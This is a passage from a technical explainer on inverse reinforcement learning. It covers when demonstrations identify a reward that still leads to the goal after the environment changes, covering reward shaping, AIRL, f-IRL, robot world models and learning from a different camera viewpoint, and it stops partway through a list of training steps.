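Some differences between rewards are harmless. Reward shaping changes a reward r into

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential, Φ, can assign any number to each state. Skalse and colleagues credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng and others. On entering a state the agent gains γ times its potential, and on the next step it loses the potential itself. The second amount comes one step later, so after discounting the two cancel. Over a long run, all that remains of the added terms is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it holds in every environment with the same states and actions.

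A shaped reward can look very different from the original. In the ring, let Φ be the highest total reward an agent can collect from each cell under A, which is 10 at G, 9 in the cells next to it, 6.56 at S and 5.90 at R1. The shaped reward is then 0 for each step along the left route and for staying at G, but the first step to the right gets 0.9 × 5.90 − 6.56 = −1.25. With the crate in place, going right gives a total of −1.25, while pacing on the left or standing still gives −6.56, so the learner goes right, as it would under A. Someone who looked only at the reward for each step might wrongly conclude that the demonstrator disliked the right side.

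Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and they include the all-zero reward, which no amount of observation can rule out. In the other kind, which they call experimental unidentifiability, two rewards have different best behaviours in some situation, but the demonstrator was never observed there. A and B differ in this second way. Their best behaviours differ when the crate is in place, and shaping never changes the best behaviour, so it cannot turn one into the other.

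### Unlimited data from one environment

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which rewards fit unlimited data. They assume finitely many states, visible actions, and a demonstrator that chooses its actions in a known way. If the demonstrator is optimal and gives every optimal action some chance of being chosen, its recordings show all the best actions in every state it visits. Rewards in the states it doesn't visit can vary almost freely, as long as they don't make leaving the recorded route worthwhile.

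Both A and B meet this condition in the ring, but they favour different actions in cells the demonstrator never entered. Under A, an agent starting at R2 would continue to the right, because that is worth 6.56 and turning back is worth 5.31. Under B, it would turn back to S and join the recorded route, because that is worth 8.10 and continuing to the right is worth 6.56. A single recording that started at R2 would therefore distinguish the two rewards without any crate.

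A demonstrator whose mistakes follow a known pattern reveals more than an optimal one. Skalse and colleagues consider demonstrators that take every action some of the time and better actions more often. Given long enough, such a demonstrator visits every cell it can reach, including R2, and B no longer fits. The rewards that still fit can differ by shaping, on transitions that the demonstrator could never reach, and by what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes but keeps the action's average reward the same. An outcome that can't occur doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything.

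This last freedom is dangerous when the environment changes. Before the crate arrived, no agent could try to step forward from L3 and remain there. A learned reward that matches A but also gives 1 for this event therefore fits all possible data from the open ring. With the crate in place, a learner with this reward can reach L3 in three steps and push against the crate forever, which is worth 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9) = 7.29, more than the 5.31 for going right. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's outcomes change between two environments, data from the first do not constrain its reward in the second at all. The proof requires rewards that may depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. If the environment stays the same, the ambiguity is usually harmless, because all the remaining rewards lead to behaviour that is optimal under the true reward.

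Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar limit by a different route. Their demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, and the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the size of the bonus (λ) and the demonstrator's complete policy. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward explains the policy and makes v the demonstrator's true long-term value:

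r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) · v(s′)

with the sum taken over all next states s′. The policy gives no information about v, so the reward has as many unknowns as there are states. In the ring there are 30 rewards to find, one for each of three actions in ten cells. The policy provides 20 independent numbers, since the three probabilities in each cell add up to one, and this leaves ten unknowns.

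Setting v to zero everywhere gives an extreme case of copying. The reward becomes λ log π(a|s), so actions the demonstrator took more often get a higher reward. This formula doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the best policy for this reward is the demonstrator's old policy in every environment. With the crate in place, the learner would still mostly try to step forward at L3. Yet this reward fits the data from the open ring as well as the demonstrator's own reward does. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a constant value function, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator never looked ahead.

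Other kinds of data rule out more reward functions. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares fragments of behaviour and makes fewer errors the more the fragments differ in return. If the fragments can have any length, including zero, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Someone could, for example, ask the demonstrator whether a step from L1 to L2 is worth anything in itself. The reward for pushing against a crate would still be undetermined if the person had only compared fragments from the open ring.

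### Observing several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch the same demonstrator under different conditions. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a cell x. Some of the shortest paths pass through another cell, y, which the agent may or may not value. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In their example, the agent prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, which shows the relative value of the two cells.

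They then ask how many environments an experimenter would need if free to design them. They assume that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. In the first stage, each environment offers the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until the best and worst states are known. In the second stage, the agent can either stay in a given state or accept a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For ten states and an error of 0.01, about 15 environments are enough.

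Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tested a setting in which they could only add walls to grids of 100 cells. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried the standard rule on many single environments with many settings of its penalty. Even the best combination of environment and penalty gave an average error of more than 5 in the cell whose value was estimated least accurately.

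Cao and colleagues show that if two demonstrators with the bonus for variety have the same reward but act in environments with sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether the environments differ enough. The test is to build a matrix from the dynamics and discount factors of the two environments and compute its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1.

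The ring with and without the crate fails this test because the rank is 11 and would have to be 19. Watching the demonstrator at L3 with the passage open and then closed shows how much more G is worth than L3, but the crate changes nothing in the other cells. A learner that has seen both versions learns to go right when the crate is between L3 and G. But if someone moves the crate back one cell, between L2 and L3, some of the rewards that fit both sets of data would make the learner push against it forever.

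A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor is far more informative here. In the open ring, two such demonstrators are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, because the discount factor affects how every cell compares with its neighbours, whereas the crate affects only one passage. Rolland and colleagues found that changing the noise in the dynamics also works. In a grid of 100 cells, they recovered the reward from two demonstrators whose moves went astray at different rates.

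They also prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the full reward if part of the state changes independently of everything the demonstrators do, as the weather does. Suppose the reward adds 5 for every hour of rain. A demonstrator can't make it rain, so the added reward never affects its behaviour. This doesn't matter for a learner in the same position, but it would for a machine that could control what the demonstrator could not, such as the temperature of a building whose occupants had no access to the thermostat.

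A learner often doesn't need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for whether every reward that fits the observed environments would also produce the best behaviour in a given new one. In a grid where wind pushed the agent, the reward was never identifiable, but demonstrators in four wind conditions were enough to train an optimal agent for other winds. The reward was also unidentifiable in an investment model, where the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but the demonstrators' data still determined the best behaviour under a new level of uncertainty.

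The main difficulty with passive recordings is obtaining suitable environments, because researchers cannot change the surroundings in an existing video. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single demonstrator could take the place of several if its surroundings change over time and it adapts to them. A large collection of videos of people opening many kinds of doors might also contain enough variation. This works only if the people share a reward and optimise it in the way the theorems assume, which real people often do not.

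### What missing actions add to the ambiguity

Skalse et al., Cao et al., Amin and Singh, and Rolland et al. all assume that the learner sees the demonstrator's actions. In the ring, leaving the actions out of the recording loses no information. Only one action leads from L1 to L2, so a learner that knows the dynamics can work out every action from two successive cells. Action labels therefore would not help the learner decide between A and B, which remain ambiguous because it observes too few situations.

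Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, give an exact formula for the gap between GAIL and GAIfO. They measure the mismatch between two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when the distributions are equal. If demonstrator and learner have the same dynamics, then

KL[μ^π(s, a) ‖ μ^E(s, a)] = KL[μ^π(s, s′) ‖ μ^E(s, s′)] + KL[μ^π(a|s, s′) ‖ μ^E(a|s, s′)]

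GAIL reduces the mismatch on the left side, and GAIfO reduces the first term on the right, though both use a different divergence from the one in this equation. The last term is the difference in the actions behind each transition, which Yang and colleagues call the inverse dynamics disagreement.

The formula follows from factoring the frequency of a complete step in two ways: μ(s, a, s′) = μ(s, a) · T(s′|s, a) = μ(s, s′) · μ(a|s, s′). Dividing the learner's frequency by the demonstrator's cancels T, because both agents have the same dynamics, and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum.

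Suppose the demonstrator's cart can push gently or push hard against its own brake, and the demonstrator pushes gently 90% of the time and the learner 50%. Their transitions are identical, so the first term is zero, but the disagreement is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. With action labels and the assumptions of Cao and colleagues, we could infer from the demonstrator's nine-to-one ratio that it values a gentle push λ log 9, or 2.2λ, more than a hard one. Without labels, the learner sees only that the cart advanced, which is consistent with any preference between the two pushes.

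Yang and colleagues tested the effect in a small grid world where they could vary the number of actions that produced the same move. With one action per move, GAIfO scored as well as GAIL, which is also given the actions. GAIfO fell further behind as the number of equivalent actions grew. GAIL's score also dropped, because the task became harder.

Yang and colleagues then tried to close the gap without action labels. The disagreement depends on the demonstrator's actions, so a learner can't compute it, but they derived an upper limit on it that falls as the learner's states and actions become more varied. Their method, IDDM, adds a reward for this variety to GAIfO's objective. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the demonstrator scored 5,747, GAIL 5,509, IDDM 2,800 and GAIfO −1,415. On four of the other five tasks, IDDM equalled or slightly exceeded GAIL.

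These scores show that IDDM imitates better, but it does not recover the missing information. With the cart, a reward for variety favours using both pushes equally often, whatever the demonstrator did. The imitator avoids committing to the wrong push, but it does not learn which one was right. Some of the improvement may also come from better exploration, a common reason for rewarding varied actions.

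Missing actions also make it harder to tell what the demonstrator did from what happened anyway. Suppose a video shows a door closing behind a person in 60% of cases. The person might push it half of the time, and it might swing shut by itself in 20% of the remaining cases, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Or the person might never touch it, and a draught might close it 60% of the time. The person may want the door shut in the first case, but in the second the recording contains no evidence about whether they do. Action labels would distinguish these cases. A learner without them needs to know how often the door closes when nobody pushes it. If that is 20% of the time, the learner can infer that the person pushes the door half of the time, and that the probability that the person caused any given closing is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

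## Extracting a reward that survives a changed environment

Several rewards can fit the same recording, and a learner that encounters the crate needs one that still leads it to the door. Adversarial imitation produces a reward, but training gradually removes the information from it. Once the learner's occupancy equals the demonstrator's, the discriminator's output D is 1/2 on every transition that either of them makes, so all these transitions earn the same reward, 0.69. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) therefore consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

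On transitions that neither agent makes, the formula for the best discriminator gives 0 divided by 0. The network's output there depends on how it generalises and on what the learner tried earlier in training. In the ring of ten cells, D might be 1/2 everywhere. A new learner would then get the same reward for any behaviour and have no reason to go to G. Or D might still be near 0 on every transition the demonstrator never made, because the learner tried them early in training. The reward would then be 0.69 times reward B, which is given for recorded transitions, and with the crate in place the learner would pace between L3 and L2.

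In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) call such a reward non-stationary because it changes whenever the policy does. The final version cannot train a new policy from scratch. A reward is useful in a changed environment only if it is a fixed function that a new learner can maximise.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the route

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the contest between policy and discriminator but gives the discriminator a particular form:

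D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

The algorithm inserts π(a|s), the current policy's probability of taking the action, into the formula and learns only f. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s). The last term is a bonus for varied behaviour, so f serves as the reward.

D still ends up at 1/2, but f does not become constant, because D is 1/2 only when exp f equals the probability of the action. If the demonstrator goes left at a fork 90% of the time and right 10%, f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right.

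This is not yet a useful goal. An f without further restrictions becomes log π^E(a|s), and in Cao and colleagues' analysis that was the extreme case of copying, a reward whose best policy is the demonstrator's old one in every environment. Fu and colleagues call it entangled with the dynamics. Cao and colleagues' formula shows what it contains. If the bonus for varied actions has size 1, the true reward depends on the state alone and the dynamics are deterministic, the formula becomes

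log π^E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the total the demonstrator can expect from s onwards. In the ring, V is highest at G and falls with distance, so the last two terms favour steps along the shorter route. They are right only while that route is open. The crate changes V but leaves r as it was.

AIRL therefore gives f the same structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward term and h is the shaping term. If training works as intended, h captures the information about the old environment, so one can discard h and train a new learner on g alone.

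For this to work, g has to end up as r and h as V, apart from constants. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ · [V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side depends only on the current state, so the right side must be the same for every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. From S the agent can reach L1, R1 and S itself, so V − h has the same value in these three cells. From L1 it can reach S, L1 and L2, so L2 has that value too. Repeating this argument around the ring shows that V − h is the same everywhere, and therefore g − r is constant. The decomposability condition of Fu and colleagues requires that such overlaps connect all states.

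The condition can fail in simple environments. If the agent in the ring has to move at every step, it can reach only the two neighbours of any cell, so the overlaps connect every second cell and leave two separate groups. With γ = 0.9, the learned reward could add 1 to the true reward in L1, L3, R5, R3 and R1 and subtract 0.9 from it in the other five cells. An agent that starts at S alternates between the groups, and after discounting, each addition cancels the subtraction before it, so no amount of data from the open ring would reveal the change. If someone puts a crate between L3 and G, an agent that pushes against it stays in L3 and collects the extra 1 at every step. From S, this gives a discounted return of 6.56, more than anything else the agent can do, even if the true reward gives 1 for each step that begins at G.

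Fu and colleagues note that the condition holds if the agent can stay put in every state and can eventually get from any state to any other. They add that all their test environments satisfy it.

AIRL can learn a reward that depends only on state, but its demonstrations must include actions. Computing D for a recorded step requires π(a|s) for the action the demonstrator took, and a video of someone walking to a door does not record that action.

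### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 applies to any method that learns a state-only reward. If the true reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition, and the learned and true rewards lead to the same optimal policy in the training environment, then the two rewards differ only by a constant. They therefore lead to the same optimal policy under any other dynamics. The stronger claim that AIRL's g equals the true reward up to a constant also requires deterministic dynamics and perfect training.

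This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' result about outcomes that first become possible in a new environment, because their proof allows a reward for the act of pushing against the crate. A state-only reward function would have to assign reward to L3 itself, which would already have changed the demonstrator's behaviour in the open ring.

The restriction also rules out reward B, which is the correct answer for a patrol route. Under B, the step from L2 to L3 earns 1 and the step from L2 to L1 earns nothing, although both begin in L2. In principle, a poor fit would reveal the mistake, because no state-only reward produces exactly the same behavior as B in a demonstrator with the bonus for variety. But a short recording of someone who hardly ever leaves the route would give little evidence of the poor fit.

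Theorem 5.2 is the converse, that a reward must be state-only to survive every change of dynamics. Fu and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that starts in state S and can press button a, which leads to state A, or button b, which leads to state B. It then returns to S, earning 1 from A or −1 from B. Rewarding the buttons instead, with 1 for pressing a and −1 for pressing b, gives the same best behaviour. But if someone swaps the buttons' effects so that a leads to B, an agent with the button reward keeps pressing a and earns a true reward of −1 every round.

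This theorem is too strong if read literally, because shaping makes a state-only reward depend on the next state as well but never changes the best behaviour. The buttons show a narrower danger, which is that a reward attached to actions can contain assumptions about where those actions lead, and these may no longer hold in a new environment.

### AIRL's transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL found a shaped version of the true reward. They then changed the dynamics at random and trained new policies on the learned rewards. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the action-dependent reward did little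 better than random behaviour.

Their maze experiment resembles the example of the wall and the crate. During training, a point had to go left around a wall to reach its goal. In the test, the walls had moved and only the right side was open. Fu and colleagues kept each learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the changed maze. Only policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal. When AIRL's reward could depend on actions, the new policy headed for the old, now-blocked path, as did a GAIL policy transferred without retraining.

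In another experiment, Fu and colleagues changed the learner's body. AIRL learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, running forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl forwards on its hind legs, a gait that was not in the demonstrations. Measured by the true reward, which is for moving forwards, this policy scored an average of 130.3 over five runs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The transferred GAIL policy scored −58.8, although GAIL had come close to the best possible result with all four legs working.

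This is much better evidence of goal recovery than a high score in the original environment, because the learner reached the demonstrator's outcome by a movement it had never seen. However, it achieved only about 41% of the score that the true reward made possible.

Two details of the set-up may have helped. In the maze and with the ant, the reward term g was a linear function of the state, while the shaping term h was a neural network. A linear function of position can favour one direction but cannot represent a winding path, so g could not easily encode the recorded route. For the ant, forward speed is a linear function of the state if the state includes velocity. Fu and colleagues also warn that a reward taken from the end of adversarial training can "forget" behaviour that an earlier policy learned from it, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. To reduce this problem,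 they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

Restricting the reward to states lowers AIRL's scores when the environment stays the same. In the standard benchmarks, with 50 demonstrations and no transfer, AIRL scored 1839.8 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, when its reward could depend on actions. It scored 891.9 with a state-only reward, compared with 1811.2 for the demonstrator. The loss was smaller on the ant (1238.6 to 1089.3) and slight on a swimming robot (139.1 to 136.4). Testing only in the original environment would therefore have favoured the version that failed in the maze.

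### Learning the reward from states alone

AIRL leaves open whether one can learn a reusable reward from recordings without actions. Ni and colleagues' method, f-IRL, does so by comparing only how often demonstrator and learner visit each state. It goes through these steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward r(s), plus a bonus for varied actions.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
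3. Train a discriminator to separate these states from the demonstrator's.
4. Use D / (1 − D) as an estimate of μ^E(s) / μ^π(s), and adjust the reward.
5. Return to step 1.

To save time, each round continues training the previous policy instead of starting a new one. The discriminator only measures how far apart the two distributions are, and its output is never used as the reward here.

The main result of the paper is an exact formula for the adjustment. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, λ the size of the bonus and L the mismatch between the two state distributions. As the parameters of the reward change, L changes by

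∇L = (1 / (λH)) · cov[Σₜ k(μ^E(sₜ) / μ^π(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ)]

The covariance is taken over the learner's episodes, and each sum is over the steps of an episode. The function k depends on the measure of mismatch. For KL[μ^E ‖ μ^π], k(u) = −u, and for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, k(u) = −log(1 + u). Because k falls as u rises, reducing L raises the reward of states in episodes that contain many states the learner visits too rarely.

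Suppose an episode lasts two steps, and the learner is equally likely to spend both at the door or both by the wall. The demonstrator spends 90% of its time at the door. The ratio μ^E / μ^π is 1.8 at the door and 0.2 by the wall, so it sums to 3.6 over an episode at the door and 0.4 over one by the wall. The number of steps at the door is 2 or 0, and its covariance with this sum is 1.6. With λ = 1, the update raises the reward at the door by 0.8 times the step size and lowers the reward by the wall by the same amount.

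The updates continue until the learner is at the door in 90% of its episodes. This happens when the reward there is 1.10 higher than by the wall. A learner with this bonus chooses between the two episodes in proportion to the exponential of their total reward, and exp(2 × 1.10) is about 9, the ratio of 90% to 10%. Both ratios are now 1, so the sum is 2 in every episode and the covariance is zero. The discriminator outputs 1/2 in both places, as in GAIfO. But here the reward only stops changing, and the difference of 1.10 remains for another learner to use.

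Like other methods that match only states, f-IRL can miss the direction of movement. If the demonstrator circles the four markers clockwise, a learner with a reward of zero everywhere matches the demonstrator's state distribution by wandering in both directions. The covariance is therefore zero from the start, and f-IRL gets no training signal about direction. A reward that depends only on position also could not express a preference for clockwise movement.

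Ni and colleagues separately tested whether the learned reward could be reused. In each of four simulated tasks, they learned a reward from one demonstration, then used it to train a new policy from scratch in the same environment. With f-IRL's rewards, these policies reached 93% of the demonstrator's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker, 102% on Half-Cheetah and 82% on Ant. A reward for staying on the recorded path would also pass this test, though a discriminator that ended up flat would fail it.

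They then repeated Fu and colleagues' experiment with the disabled ant and included maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2008 method that raises each state's reward by μ^E(s) − μ^π(s). With a state-only reward, this method doesn't need recorded actions either.

| What the disabled ant used | Needs recorded actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | – | 315.5 |
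| New policy trained on the maximum entropy reward | No | 145.5 |
| New policy trained on the f-IRL reward | No | 141.1 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | Yes | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy from the intact ant | Yes | −58.8 |

Ni and colleagues took the AIRL figure from the earlier paper, so the comparison between the methods is loose. They list −29.9 for the GAIL policy, which is its score in the maze. They also report 232.5 for f-IRL, but this is its best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, not an average. The table still supports the claim that leaving out actions need not prevent transfer. Two methods that use only states did about as well as one that also uses actions, on a task whose goal can be read from the states. The older method's result also suggests that the benefit comes from learning a fixed reward over states rather than from f-IRL's particular formula.

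### When AIRL's rewards transfer

When Ni and colleagues ran AIRL themselves on the disabled ant, they could not reproduce the published score. They also identify a weakness in its theory. AIRL's f is a fixed reward only once the learner has matched the demonstrator exactly. Until then, the best discriminator gives

f(s, a) = log π(a|s) + log[μ^E(s, a) / μ^π(s, a)]

and both terms change with the policy. A reward that someone extracts slightly too early therefore still contains traces of the learner's own mistakes.

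Other researchers have also had trouble transferring AIRL's rewards. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause. They find the decomposability condition too restrictive and hard to verify, and propose another in its place. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that an agent following the optimal policy moves from each state to each other state, and I the identity matrix. They argue that, when γ is close to 1, one can identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when

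rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

This holds whenever the agent ends up in the same part of the environment no matter where it starts. Since P is usually unknown, Zhang and colleagues treat its entries as random and prove that the condition almost certainly holds if there are many states. They conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer has another cause.

The ring in which the agent must keep moving is a counterexample to the condition. Its demonstrator always ends up alternating between G and a neighbouring cell, so the rank is 9, as required. Yet nobody can detect a reward that adds some amount in every second cell and subtracts γ times as much in the others. The proof averages over the demonstrator's actions, which discards the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately. Fu and colleagues' argument used that requirement to determine the reward. The random model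 is also far from most physical tasks, because it assumes that nearly every state can directly follow any other, while a robot can only move to nearby positions.

Zhang and colleagues' practical proposal does not depend on this theorem. They suspect that the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL can disturb the learned reward. Some algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from the current policy's behaviour. Others, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), also reuse old data, which speeds up learning but, they say, adds variance that disturbs the reward. They therefore learn the reward with PPO in the original environment and train the new policy with SAC in the changed one.

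They tested this combination on five transfers to a changed environment. Three were between mazes with different walls, and two of those ended in the same maze. In the other two, the ant had two legs disabled or its legs doubled in length. With five runs per setting, the combination did clearly better overall than the alternatives and came close to a policy trained on the true reward. The rewards they learned with SAC transferred badly. This may also explain the failed replication by Ni and colleagues, who had rebuilt AIRL with SAC. These experiments strengthen the case that a state-only reward can survive moved walls or a changed body. However, as in Fu and colleagues' work, the demonstrations included actions.

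### World models and real robots

All the changed environments so far were simulations. In the real world, inverse reinforcement learning has been impractical because the learner needs so much practice. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reduces this practice with a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of an action. The method, MPAIL2, is the successor to the planning method that Han, Bao and others published in 2025. It starts without any pretrained networks and receives task recordings that contain no actions or rewards.

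MPAIL2's encoder turns each observation into a short code, and its world model predicts the next code from the current one and the robot's action. MPAIL2 also learns a reward for transitions between codes. Before each movement, a planner generates many possible action sequences and predicts where each would lead. It adds up the predicted rewards and a value, which estimates the reward after the sequence ends, and favours the sequences with the highest totals. The encoder and world model train only on prediction. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value also shape the encoder, the codes collapsed in four of five runs, and the reward could not be used to distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own attempts.

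The reward r(z, z′) is trained to be high on average for the demonstrator's transitions and low for those in a store of all the robot's past attempts. Because the store includes past failures, the reward keeps separating them from the demonstrated behaviour instead of becoming flat. If the robot stood still in half of the stored transitions and matched the demonstrator perfectly in the other half, a discriminator would output 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for the demonstrator's transitions and 0 for standing still, provided the demonstrator never stood still. But the reward may favour the recorded route rather than the outcome. It also depends on pairs of codes, so Theorem 5.1 does not apply to it.

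In three tabletop tasks, with three training runs per task, the best saved versions of MPAIL2 succeeded in 100% of trials at pushing a block, 82% at picking up an object and placing it, and 55% at putting a mug on a plate. The final versions reached 62%, 68% and 35%. Choosing the best version required success labels, which a user without a known goal would not have. Behaviour cloning, which also received the actions, reached 94%, 12% and 34%. MPAIL2 learned pick-and-place in less than 40 minutes.

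In the first minutes of training, the robot went through the demonstrated motion even after missing the object. After about ten minutes, it began to retry the grasp before moving on. This resembles goal recovery, and copying only the arm's path would not produce it. But the recordings also show the object, and matching the full transitions can produce the retry without a separate representation of the goal. When the robot carries on with an empty gripper, the object stays on the table as the arm moves away, a transition that does not occur in the demonstrations.

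Han and colleagues also report transfer, but in a different sense from Fu and colleagues. They changed the task, for example by having the robot push the block in the opposite direction. The networks, including the reward network, started with their old weights and continued to train. On the new pushing task, the best version reached a 90% success rate after 20 minutes, compared with 88% after 50 minutes when training from scratch. For pick-and-place, the success rate rose from 53% to 94%. Han and colleagues think the robot mainly reused what it had learned about recognising and moving objects.

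Testing whether the reward captures the goal would require freezing the reward after training, placing an obstacle on the recorded path, and letting the planner search for another route. MPAIL2 suits this test because its world model could learn about the obstacle while the reward stayed fixed. The published transfer experiments do not include such a test. They show that the robot can reuse its knowledge of the world, but not that its reward would lead it around an obstacle.

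## Learning from a different camera viewpoint

So far, the learner has received data about the demonstrator and itself in the same form, as joint angles, positions on a map or pictures from one kind of camera. But a camera in the corner of the room and a camera on the robot's head record different images of the same walk to the door.

Adversarial imitation fails badly in this situation. Suppose a window is always visible from the corner camera but never from the robot's camera. The discriminator can then separate the two sets of images by the window alone. It outputs a D near 1 for every recorded frame and near 0 for every frame from the learner, so the learner's reward, −log(1 − D), is close to 0 whether the robot walks to the door or stands still. Because the two sets of images don't overlap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum for every policy.

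Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, expected a discriminator to quickly pick up differences in camera viewpoint and use them as a strong signal. Their method hides the viewpoint from the discriminator, and removing that part hurt performance in all three test tasks. A policy trained on images from one viewpoint also failed when they applied it directly to images from the other.

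### When equal images mean equal states

With a single camera, matching images can be as good as matching states. Let g be the map from a state to its image. Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2018), in *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove the equivalence for the case where g is one-to-one, which means that no two states produce the same image. Each pair of successive images then occurs exactly as often as the pair of states behind it:

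μ^π(g(s), g(s′)) = μ^π(s, s′)

The best discriminator's output depends only on how often the demonstrator and the learner each produce a given sample. It is therefore the same for images as for states, and a learner that matches the video also matches the transitions. A single image does not show speed, so the map g from states to images is not one-to-one if the state includes velocity. Chaudhury and colleagues note that only the pairs of images need to be distinct, and two successive frames usually show how fast something moves.

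The proof uses the same g for both agents. If each agent has its own camera, the argument fails even when both maps are one-to-one, because one state then has two images.

If several states share an image, matching the images fixes only their total frequency:

μ^π(I) = Σ μ^π(s), with the sum taken over all states s for which g(s) = I

To a camera directly above a button, for example, a finger pressing it and a finger hovering just over it may look the same. If the demonstrator presses the button in 10% of frames, a learner that hovers over it in 10% of frames matches the video perfectly without ever pressing it. Chaudhury and colleagues name lost depth and occlusion as the two cases where their assumption fails in a three-dimensional world. When a hand passes behind a cereal box, the video doesn't show whether the hand flipped a switch there. A second camera might show what happened, but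 more recordings from the same camera would not.

Chaudhury and colleagues tested image matching on simulated tasks without such blind spots, though the viewpoint stayed essentially the same throughout. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, their learner scored 3,054 after a single video, compared with 3,607 for GAIL, which received states and actions. On a two-legged walker it needed more videos, scoring 2,506 with one and 5,606 with 25, while GAIL scored about 5,600 in both cases. Results were similar when they simulated a shaking camera by cropping each side of the demonstration frames by up to 5%. In another test, the learner imitated YouTube videos of the same simulated robot it controlled.

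A one-to-one map can also be inverted. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer*, Karnan, Torabi and colleagues (2022) train a network on the learner's own images and joint readings to estimate the readings from three successive frames. They apply it to the demonstrator's video, so that the discriminator compares estimated states instead of images. In six simulated tasks, this worked better than comparing images directly. But the network was trained only on images from the learner's camera, so it may give wrong estimates for a video from another angle. Karnan and colleagues leave differences in viewpoint to future work.

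### Hiding the camera from the discriminator

The approach of Stadie and colleagues is to train an encoding of images from which nobody can tell which camera took them. Such an encoding has domain-invariant features. They split the discriminator into three networks:

- The feature extractor, F, turns an image o into a list of numbers, F(o).
- The behaviour classifier, D, receives the features of frames t and t + 4 and outputs the probability that they show the demonstrator's expert behaviour.
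- The camera classifier, C, receives the features of frame t and outputs the probability that they come from the demonstrator's side.

D receives two frames because a single frame doesn't show whether a point far from its target is moving badly or just started far away. Stadie and colleagues found that no single gap between the frames was best for every task, but a gap of four steps worked well in all of them. Adding the second frame improved results only slightly, while hiding the camera viewpoint was essential.

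The cross-entropy, CE, measures how wrong a classifier's probabilities are. Averaged over the training samples, the two losses are

L_behaviour = CE(D(F(oₜ), F(oₜ₊₄)), behaviour label)

L_camera = CE(C(F(oₜ)), camera label)

D is trained to reduce the first loss and C to reduce the second. F has to help D and hinder C, so it is trained to reduce

L_behaviour − λ · L_camera

where the weight λ sets how much hiding the camera matters compared with recognising the behaviour.

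Reversing a sign during training lets a program train all three networks at once. Training computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, working backwards from the output through the layers. Where this calculation passes from C into F, the program reverses its sign. The signal that makes C better at telling the cameras apart then changes F to make this harder.

One round of training goes through these steps:

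1. Run the learner's policy and store the images from its camera.
2. Mix them with recordings from the demonstrator's side that show successes and failures.
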